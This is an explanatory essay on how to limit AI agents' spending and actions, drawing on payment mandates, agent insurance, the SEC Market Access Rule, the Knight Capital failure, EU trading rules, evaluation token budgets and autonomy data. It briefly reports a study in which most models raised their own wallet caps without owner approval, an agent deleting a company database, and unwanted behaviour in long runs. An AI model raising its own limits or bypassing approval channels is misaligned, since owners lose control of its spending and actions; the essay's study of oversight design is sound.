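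This separation is weaker when one company provides the shopping agent, the trusted surface and the payment details, as AP2 allows. The checks must still run in ordinary code, but the same company sells the agent, shows the user the limit and enforces it. With a VRP, the customer's bank enforces the limit on payments that another company sends, which protects better against one company's mistake.

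A payment within the limits can still be one the customer doesn't want. stateless.group's *A supervisory framework ensuring consumer protections for PSD2 payments in the UK* (2021) warns that disputes are more likely when the customer isn't present for each payment. In a dispute under AP2, the parties can use signed mandates and receipts to help establish what the user approved, but these records don't return the money by themselves.

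### When each bank sees only part of the spending

The argument assumes that one party sees everything the agent spends. A VRP that works without the customer present has a fixed payee, so a customer whose agent pays ten merchants this way needs ten consents. If each allows £1,000 a month, the agent can spend £10,000 a month in total. The customer's bank can see all ten consents, but the standard treats each one separately. Another type of VRP leaves the payee open, but the payment provider must then authenticate the customer, so the agent can't pay by itself.

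If the customer uses several banks or wallets, none of them can calculate the total. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, notes that cumulative budgets may need a shared record that all the companies handling a payment can use. Its 2026 draft framework for agent payments proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where companies could register and look up what a consumer has authorised. This is still a proposal, and the draft was open for public comment until 30 September.

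A shared record would be useful but hard to run. Two wallets that check it at the same moment could both spend the last £100, as in Khan's test of shared counters. Each wallet would therefore have to reserve the money before spending it. The record would also reveal a lot about what a person buys and where.

For now, a customer could get much the same protection by giving the agent access to only one account. If the customer pays in £1,000 each month and the account has no overdraft, the agent can't spend more than the balance across all its VRPs and wallets. Unused money would carry over unless the customer moved it out. This seems better than keeping ten separate limits consistent, although it doesn't work if the agent also has access to a credit card.

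### Limits that users accept without thinking

A customer may formally set the limit without really choosing it. Open Banking lets providers pre-fill the limits, as long as the customer can change them. Someone with a £60 monthly phone bill might accept a suggested limit of £1,000 because changing it takes effort, which leaves an extra £940 a month exposed for no benefit.

Open Banking also tells providers to keep the limits "sufficiently narrow" and appropriate to the customer's circumstances. stateless.group says providers shouldn't propose looser limits than necessary, and lists large maximum payments and distant or missing end dates among the things that increase the risk. These rules are sensible, but providers have some reason to set generous limits, since a refused payment may mean a complaint or a lost sale.

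In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate, including the amount. The agent must then restate the task as it understands it, and the user must approve the mandate. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may propose a limit based on that misunderstanding, such as $2,000 for a business-class flight when the user wanted economy. The approval screen could reduce this risk by having the user type the total, or by comparing the proposed amount with what the user normally spends.

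### Harm that doesn't cost the payer anything

A spending cap protects the payer, but an agent can harm other people while spending little or none of the user's money. It could book tables at 20 restaurants for the same evening and leave them all unused, or forward a friend's medical details to a stranger. The user may also have little reason to set a stricter limit, because someone else bears the loss.

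*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes a scheme that covers more kinds of harm. The company operating the agent registers a promise about what the agent won't do and deposits money to back it. A promise can rule out deleting data without permission or sending information to unapproved recipients, or it can limit the number of actions or the total spent. The scheme records each promise on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the company can't secretly edit.

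A user who believes the agent has broken a promise puts down a deposit and files a claim. A verifier then checks the log of the agent's actions. If the claim is correct, the user gets the deposit back and a fixed payout; otherwise, the company keeps the deposit. The user also wins if the company doesn't produce a matching log within three days, so the company can't avoid paying by losing the evidence.

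This kind of cap doesn't block any payments. It also gives the company only a limited reason to prevent large overruns, because the company pays out at most once per session for each promise. If an agent has promised to spend no more than $500 and the payout is $200, the company owes $200 whether the agent spends $510 or $5,000. Like Coinbase's cap, the check covers only one session at a time.

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on three sets of agent tasks that covered many kinds of rules. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents' software to record approvals and actions more explicitly. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both cases. Spending totals are probably easier to check than most of these rules, since the log should contain the amounts.

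The scheme also does little for outsiders, because only someone who took part in the session and is registered as its claimant can file a claim. The restaurants with empty tables would get nothing. Harms like these need limits set by someone other than the payer, such as a booking service that restricts how many tables one person can hold.

### Getting more money once the limit is reached

These schemes also differ in how an agent gets permission to spend more.

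| Scheme | Who can ask for more | Who decides | What happens to the old limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRP consent | The customer or the payment provider | The customer, at the bank | It stays in force until it expires or the customer cancels it |
| Cloudflare wallet | The agent | The wallet's owner or an administrator | The agent can spend whatever extra the owner approves |
| Hua and colleagues' registered promise | The company that operates the agent | The same company | It can't change, so the company registers a new promise |

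A fresh consent takes the most effort, which gives the customer a chance to reconsider, but it can also be precise. If an agent has used its £1,000 and the customer wants it to pay another £200 for a repair, the customer could authorise a second consent for the repair company. This consent would have a limit of £200 for a month from the date of consent and expire after a week. The original limit would stay the same, whereas raising it to £1,200 would allow an extra £200 every month.

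A request from the agent is quicker and suits small purchases, but small approvals can add up, as they do when an operator keeps resuming a halted run. So the request should show the total for the period as well as the new amount. The owner also needs a source other than the agent, such as an invoice, to confirm what the money is for.

A rule that only the owner may raise a spending cap works only if the agent can't give approval on the owner's behalf. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten models raised their own wallet cap in at least one run, although the owner was meant to approve changes. Approval therefore has to go through a channel the agent can't reach, and the trusted surface in AP2 needs to meet that condition too.

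Hua and colleagues' scheme is the strictest about changing an existing limit, but the company that operates the agent still chooses the limit. A user who wants a lower cap can't impose one, and a company that finds its limit burdensome can register a weaker one for later customers. The fixed record is still useful because the company can't claim after an overrun that the limit was higher all along.

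Dakota keeps counting money already spent after someone amends the limit, which is a useful rule for any extension. An agent that has spent its full $1,000 gets only $200 more if the limit rises to $1,200. Dakota also doesn't let an amendment change the period, since that would move past payments into different periods. Without such rules, someone could approve what looks like a 20% increase but more than doubles what the agent can spend.

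## Limits on automated trading: a total required by law and controlled by the broker

A shopper who uses AP2 can leave the total budget out of a mandate, but every US stockbroker with direct access to an exchange must limit the total that it and each of its customers can put at risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted this requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, or the "Market Access Rule". The rule is a useful precedent for AI agents because it deals with software that can act a thousand times a second and specifies who must control the limit.

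### 120,000 orders of $6,000

Only members can trade directly on US exchanges, and only registered brokers can become members, so everyone else trades through a broker. By 2010, many brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, sometimes without anyone checking the orders first. Traders called this unchecked access "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which introduced the rule, cites estimates that naked access made up 10% to 38% of US share trading.

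The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably allow it. If nobody notices the fault for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires two kinds of financial control. The broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance for its customers and itself, and reject any order that would exceed them "in the aggregate". It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or because they duplicate other orders.

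The rule therefore combines a cumulative limit with per-action limits. In the SEC's example, a check for duplicates might catch the faulty program if its orders were identical, while the cumulative limit would work even if they all differed.

Other parts of the rule don't involve totals. For example, the broker must block orders for securities a customer isn't allowed to trade, and only people the broker has approved may use the trading systems.

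### What counts towards the total

A broker must count orders when they enter the market, before anyone knows whether they will lead to a trade. Goldman Sachs suggested counting only completed trades, but the SEC kept the stricter method because a fast program can build a large exposure before its first trades appear in the count.

Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million, has bought shares worth $700,000 and has open orders for another $200,000. If the customer sends a new order for $150,000, the broker must reject it, because the total would be $1.05 million. This works like the reservations in Khan's software and has the same drawback of refusing some actions that would have fit within the limit.

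The SEC allows brokers to reduce this waste. Some trading strategies involve cancelling most orders, so a broker may count an open order at less than its full value if a reasonable model shows that it is unlikely to be executed. If the model estimates a 10% chance, the broker could count the $200,000 as $20,000 and the new order as $15,000, and the order would go through. The broker must keep checking the model's accuracy. But a model based on normal trading is least reliable when a program malfunctions, which is when the limit matters most.

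Splitting a limit between exchanges causes waste too. The SEC describes a customer with a total limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it can't raise the limit at one exchange to make up for what the customer hasn't used at another. A $300,000 order at one exchange would be refused even if the customer had used none of the limits at the other four. Khan found the same problem when he gave each agent its own share of a budget.

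The rule's text doesn't specify a period for the limit. It limits the broker's exposure, which can fall as well as rise. For example, when a customer cancels an open order, that order no longer puts anything at risk. By contrast, the total under a monthly spending cap normally only rises until the month ends.

A similar limit could work for some agents. A company could allow an agent at most 20 unreviewed changes to the company's website at any time. Each time a person checked a change, the agent could make another. The count would fall when a review had reduced the risk, rather than at midnight. This would suit work whose mistakes take an unpredictable time to find, but only if reviewers read the changes. If someone approved all 20 without reading them, the agent could make 20 more with no reduction in risk.

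An exposure limit also doesn't necessarily cap losses over time. A program that loses $5,000 a day on small trades could lose more than $1 million in a year without ever having $1 million at risk. A broker that wants to prevent this needs a separate limit on losses.

### Who picks the number and who controls it

The SEC requires a limit but lets the broker choose the amount after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. It expects the broker to document the decision. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that a broker should be able to show why it chose a figure and how that figure meaningfully limits the broker's exposure. A threshold of $10 billion for a customer who trades $1 million a day would be hard to defend.

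Having the broker set the limit is a good answer to the objection that a regulator can't know what limit is reasonable for each firm. The regulator only has to judge whether the broker's reasons make sense. But it may not look at those reasons until it examines the broker or something goes wrong.

The customer can't change a limit once the broker has chosen it, because the rule puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may use software from another company, or tools that an exchange provides, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer and only the broker can adjust the settings. Even a sister company of the broker can't adjust them if it trades through that broker.

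The SEC says the broker should control the limits because it is responsible for every order under its identification code and takes the immediate financial risk, and because a customer who controlled them would be "policing itself". In 2009, for example, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

Some firms argued that exchanges should run certain checks instead of brokers, since an exchange can treat all its members' orders alike. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible. That seems right for a cumulative limit, because an exchange sees only the orders sent to it. If five exchanges each enforced a limit of $1 million, a customer could put $5 million at risk.

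The rule has two main exceptions:

- A broker may hand some controls to a customer that is also a registered broker and has better access to the person behind the trades. This requires a written contract and a thorough check of the customer. It can cover controls such as monitoring for insider trading, but not the financial thresholds, and the original broker remains responsible.
- Brokers that pass orders from one exchange to another, solely to meet rules about getting the best price, don't have to repeat most of the checks. They must still block orders that look like mistakes.

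The rule also covers brokers that trade for themselves. These brokers control their own limits, so the rule can't rely on keeping that control away from the trader. It relies on reviews instead. The broker must review its controls at least once a year and keep a record of each review, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page for members of FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, describes periodic testing as the basis for this certification.

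### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight's trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 it installed new code so that its customers could join a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the reused setting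 reached that server on 1 August, they started Power Peg.

Power Peg originally had its own cumulative limit. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete.

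SMARS sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. They led to more than four million trades in over 397 million shares of 154 companies. The average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, in 80 of the companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's staff accidentally made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

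Several of Knight's systems held information that could have helped to stop the orders.

| Source | What it recorded | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emails | 97 messages before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| Order-handling system | That the parent orders were complete | It didn't send this information to SMARS |
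| The "33 Account" | Trades that Knight couldn't match to an unfilled order, under a position limit of $2 million | The limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders |
| PMON, a monitoring tool | The growing positions, which senior staff saw when the market opened | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy |

The $2 million limit is the most relevant to AI agents. Knight had set the limit, its software kept a running total, and senior staff could see the total rising. But no software compared the total with the limit and blocked orders that would exceed it. If all the unwanted positions went into the 33 Account and grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. By the end, they were more than 3,000 times the limit.

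Staff couldn't make up for the missing connection. At that pace, another $740 million in positions would have built up if someone had taken five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect SMARS. The 33 Account also combined positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

For an agent, the equivalent mistake would be a dashboard that shows $6 million spent against a $2,000 budget while the agent keeps spending. Looking at the dashboard isn't enough to confirm that a limit is enforced, but a deployer can test this by setting a very low limit and checking that the next action fails.

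### What a working limit would have saved

An automatic firm-wide limit would have reduced Knight's loss but not prevented it, because it would have had to leave room for the firm's normal trading. If Knight had set the limit at $500 million, unwanted positions growing at an even pace would have reached it in a little over three minutes, and a proportional loss would have been about $35 million. The limit would also have blocked legitimate orders from Knight's customers until someone fixed the problem.

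A limit on SMARS alone could have been lower. The rule tells brokers to set finer thresholds by sector, security or otherwise where appropriate.

The best limit was probably the size of the parent orders. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, SMARS should not buy 1,100. This check needs no estimate of what is normal for the firm. It resembles the task budgets in Agent Contracts, except that the task fixes the amount exactly. Some agents' tasks also fix an exact amount. An agent with 200 invoices to pay has no reason to make a 201st payment, even if plenty of money remains.

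Knight's annual review and certificate didn't reveal the gap. In its first review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, although the rule requires the chief executive to certify that the controls themselves comply. According to the SEC, the wording was a drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed.

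A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the tests behind it. It still gives a senior person a reason to ask for those tests, which most spending caps for AI agents do not.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the risk of such a loss probably gives brokers a stronger reason to maintain their limits than the risk of a penalty does.

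Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. A limit based on a broker's own exposure protects these investors only indirectly, since a fairly small amount of money can move the price of a share that few people trade.

### Raising a limit and releasing a blocked order

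Under the US rule, only the broker may change a customer's limit during the trading day. The SEC suggests that brokers set up early warnings so they can act before a customer reaches the limit. It also expects them to keep checking whether each limit is still appropriate and to adjust it promptly if not.

The text of the rule doesn't require a second person to approve an increase. It gives control of the limit to the broker rather than the customer, but it doesn't require the broker to separate its sales staff from its risk staff. A broker earns more when a customer trades more, so an employee who wants to keep a valuable customer happy may be too willing to raise the limit. The broker would need its own procedures to prevent that.

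European rules are more specific about exceptions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Under Article 15 of the UK version, a firm sets its own risk limits, taking into account factors such as its capital, trading strategy and how long it has used algorithms. Its software must block orders that could break those limits. If a firm gives clients direct access to a market, the regulation requires it to base the clients' limits on the credit and risk limits it sets for them, much as the US rule does.

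Sometimes a firm still wants to send an order that its software has blocked. Article 15 allows this under four conditions:

- the exception applies to a specific trade
- it is temporary, and the circumstances are exceptional
- the firm's risk management function verifies it
- a designated person at the firm authorises it.

Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million, has $9.5 million at risk and wants to place an order for $800,000. If risk management and the designated person agree, the order goes through and the total rises to $10.3 million. The limit is still $10 million, so the software blocks the next order as well. If the firm had instead raised the limit to $11 million, its traders could have placed another $700,000 of orders without anyone reviewing them.

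This is stricter than the arrangements for most AI agents, because an exception for a single action makes the reviewer look at what the money is for. When an administrator raises an engineer's monthly cap in Fastly's product, by contrast, the extra money can go to any request, including those from an agent stuck in a loop.

The separate risk check is also valuable, because risk staff, like the administrators of spending caps, usually have less at stake than the person who wants to go ahead. But both checks take place within the same firm, and Article 15 doesn't require the designated person to come from outside the trading desk. It also doesn't limit the number of exceptions, which can add up as small top-ups to an agent's wallet can.

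Article 15 also requires the firm to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a trading strategy automatically. When the algorithm reaches that limit, the software shuts the trading system down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Under a daily limit, by contrast, a faulty program could start again the next morning. The Article 15 rule would also work for an AI agent that keeps retrying a failed task, provided that the person who restarts it first finds out why it was repeating itself.

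Blocking new orders may not be enough, because earlier ones may still be waiting at an exchange. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* therefore requires the firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. An AI agent can also leave scheduled payments or emails waiting to go out, so stopping the agent doesn't fully stop the spending unless the deployer stops these too.

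### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

If an AI agent trades US shares through a broker, the Market Access Rule already covers its orders. SEC staff say the rule's controls apply to every order, whether a trader enters it by hand or a computer generates it. The broker can enforce the limit without knowing how the agent makes decisions.

The comparison is weaker for agents that do other kinds of work. A broker can add up most of its exposure in dollars, but nobody can say how many dollars a deleted customer record or an email to the wrong person should count for. But the European trading rules also limit the number of messages a firm may send, and they require firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and trading conditions change. A deployer could likewise set separate limits on payments, emails and deletions without deciding what each one is worth. It would then have to choose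 and maintain several limits, and an agent could do moderate damage in each category while staying within every limit.

Trading also has a single place to enforce a limit, because every order to an exchange has to go through a broker. An office agent might send email through one company, edit files through another and buy supplies through a third, so none of them can see everything it does. A deployer can send all of an agent's actions through its own gateway, but this works only if the agent has no passwords or accounts that let it bypass the gateway.

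However, the law helped to create this checkpoint. Before the rule, a substantial share of US trading reached the exchanges without any check by a broker. Regulators could in principle require a similar checkpoint for some agent actions, such as payments, where banks already have to approve each transfer. A checkpoint for everything an agent might write, send or delete is much harder to imagine.

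Even in trading, each broker's limit covers only the orders that pass through that broker, so it doesn't limit a customer's total across the whole market. A bank's limit likewise covers only the payments that pass through that bank.

The biggest difference is that a broker has more reason to enforce a limit than an email provider does. A broker is registered, regulators can inspect it, and it may lose its own money if a customer exceeds the limit. An email provider usually loses nothing when an agent sends 10,000 mistaken messages, so it has little reason to enforce a strict limit on the deployer's behalf.

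The SEC's reasoning still gives some guidance, because it gives control of the limit to the party that bears the risk rather than the party that wants to make the trade. For most agents, the deployer is responsible for the agent's work, so the deployer should control the limit and the operator shouldn't be able to raise it alone. But the deployer also profits from the work, so its position is closer to Knight's than to that of a broker supervising a customer. This makes a separate risk check inside the company more important.

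A European-style exception would help in the case of the agent that stopped after 12 payments of $40. If one of the 188 remaining invoices is urgent, someone in finance can check it and a named manager can release that payment, while the $500 limit still blocks the other 187. If all 188 turn out to be genuine, approving them one at a time would be slow, and the manager would probably stop reading them carefully. In that case, $500 was the wrong limit for the job, and the company should set a new total of $8,000, record why, and have someone other than the operator approve it.

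## Evaluation budgets and long runs: what a larger limit lets an agent do

A limit on an agent's tokens, money or running time restricts which tasks it can complete, because some take more work than the limit allows. The best evidence comes from model evaluations, in which researchers give agents a set of tasks and a fixed budget and count how many they complete. An agent that fails with a $10 budget may succeed with $100, so anyone who raises its limit may also change what it can do.

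### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested five models on unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose for their importance and difficulty. For each problem, the agent had one attempt to write a proof or disproof that software could check, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

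OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, which brought the total to five solved problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, so the average cost of a solved problem rose from about $10,000 to at least $44,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
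|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The increase from two to five doesn't isolate the effect of a larger budget, because Epoch AI also varied the agent's set-up and the number of attempts. Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so the original cap would have ended those attempts. But Astra also failed twice on each of these problems, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. Extra money didn't help on most problems, and Epoch AI's 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed.

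A pricing mistake in the original test allows a cleaner comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software charged each attempt at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. Astra solved a third problem in this test, but the researchers didn't count it because the solution cost $405 at the true prices. With the same set-up and one attempt per problem, Astra therefore solved two problems within $300 and three within about $550.

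A single extra problem is weak evidence, and the agent also had the wrong figure for its remaining budget. Its budget tool showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300. A company that sets its limits in dollars could make the same mistake if it switched to a new model without updating its price list.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions show that a score of 3% at $300 was a poor guide to how long the problems would stay unsolved, though they don't measure the effect of budget either.

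### The same models with more tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run better-controlled comparisons. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five standard benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

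The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first reached its best score on a task. A run with a cap of ten million tokens therefore also shows what the model had achieved after one million, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. But an agent that knew it had only one million tokens might have worked differently.

The table also includes two AISI hacking tests. One is a set of 71 short exercises, and the other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

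| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | A minority |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
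| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Short hacking exercises | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five |

A model that gains little from a larger budget may still improve with an even larger one. TerminalBench's larger budget was only 37% above the usual one, and at the same rate of improvement, a tenfold increase in budget would add about nine points. The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks, because the test used only 12 problems, each worth about eight points.

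Scores can also level off because a model can't do the remaining steps or because it has few left to do. On The Last Ones, the oldest model stopped improving because it apparently couldn't do the later steps, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had already completed most of them. AISI had found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they weren't. Most deployed agents have nobody to check their answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to the gain in ordinary use.

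A larger token budget can cost little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. An engineer with a $400 monthly cap could pay for 40 average runs, so a cap that a company considers modest may do little to limit what its agents can achieve.

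AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, helps explain these results. In software and hacking tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens.

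### Extending a run beyond what anyone tested

An evaluation that stops at a certain budget gives little evidence of what the agent could do with ten times as much. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold in a risk assessment. AISI did find that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points.

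In that example, the budget doubles about 4.6 times and the success rate rises by 25 points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, raising the limit by 20% would add about 1.4 points, and raising it tenfold would add about 18. A single small extension is unlikely to matter much, but 13 extensions of 20% multiply the budget by more than ten, even though each one looks minor to the person who approves it.

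A deployer could deal with this by recording the largest budget at which the agent has been tested. If the normal limit is 4 million tokens and the test allowed 10 million, an operator could extend a run to 10 million, but 50 million would require a new test. This rule would be excessive for an agent that summarises reports, but makes more sense for one that can run code or use passwords, because greater ability could do more harm there.

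The ceiling also has to cover repeated runs. joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that many short attempts can match one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget this way worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks such as software engineering, where the agent builds on its earlier work. A per-run limit is therefore more restrictive for long projects, unless each new run can open the files that the last one saved.

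An unchanged limit can let an agent do more over time. Newer models solved harder tasks, and on four of six benchmarks they needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. When token prices fall, a dollar limit also covers more work. AWS advises customers to review any change that makes an agent's steps more expensive, but a change that makes them cheaper or more effective deserves a review too.

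More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that extra spending improved results on a test of hacking but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defending against attacks. AISI suggests that gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A larger budget may do much less for an agent that drafts strategy papers.

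These tests also measure whether an agent can complete a task, not whether it would try something harmful. Some harm takes very little work. A single command deleted PocketOS's database. A low token limit can make long, difficult projects less likely to succeed, but an agent can still cause harm within that limit.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Discussions of long runs often use the word "horizon" for different lengths of time.

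| Meaning | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit period | How long a count runs before it resets | 24 hours |
| Running time | How long the agent works before it stops | 40 minutes |
| METR's time horizon | How long a skilled person would need for tasks of a certain difficulty | 5 hours |

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates the third measure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people who complete it. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

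p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. With *k* = 1 and a horizon of five hours, the agent would complete a 75-minute task 80% of the time.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It isn't a recommended run length, because agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete successfully. Suppose a deployer reads that an agent has a five-hour horizon and lets it work for five hours. If it works five times as fast as a person, it can attempt a task that would take a person 25 hours, far beyond its horizon.

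The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) cited a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same article, METR warns against assuming that an agent can take over all tasks shorter than its horizon, since some work needs a success rate above 98%.

A model's time horizon also depends on its token budget in the test. For its short hacking exercises, AISI uses a stricter time horizon, based on an 80% chance of success. It estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts this horizon from about two hours to 14 for the best models. The lower budget understates what they can do, but AISI kept it in some tests because models with the larger budget succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

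Success on these tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgement. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How long people let Claude Code work

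Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in real use before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline may reflect an influx of new users and a return to more narrowly defined work after the holidays.

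Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The change may also be partly because experienced users give Claude Code harder tasks.

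These figures can help a deployer estimate how disruptive reviews would be. If a company's engineers start 1,000 turns a day and the software requires a review after 45 minutes of continuous work, about one turn a day will need one. That disrupts little work, but an agent could still work for six hours and 40 minutes without a review, over ten turns of 40 minutes each. The software should instead count the agent's working time since a person last checked the results, and a message such as "Continue." shouldn't reset that count.

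Anthropic's study can't show that 45 minutes is safe, because it records how long users let agents work rather than how much harm follows. It's better to start from the damage an agent could do before the next review. If an agent could cause $600 of damage an hour and the company will accept at most $100, someone needs to check its work every ten minutes. These checks wouldn't interrupt most turns like those in the study, where the median turn lasts 45 seconds.

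The evidence also comes from only one company's product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the results quickly. A mistake in legal or financial work may take much longer to find. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. That advice seems right for routine coding but less convincing for irreversible actions.

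### Testing agents for as long as they will run

A long run gives an agent more chances to do something unwanted, even if its ability stays the same. If the risk were 1% in each hour, independently of the others, the risk over 24 hours would be

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%.

The hourly risk may also rise during a run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Some staff with access to a model designed to work for very long periods observed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and trained the model to keep following instructions for longer.

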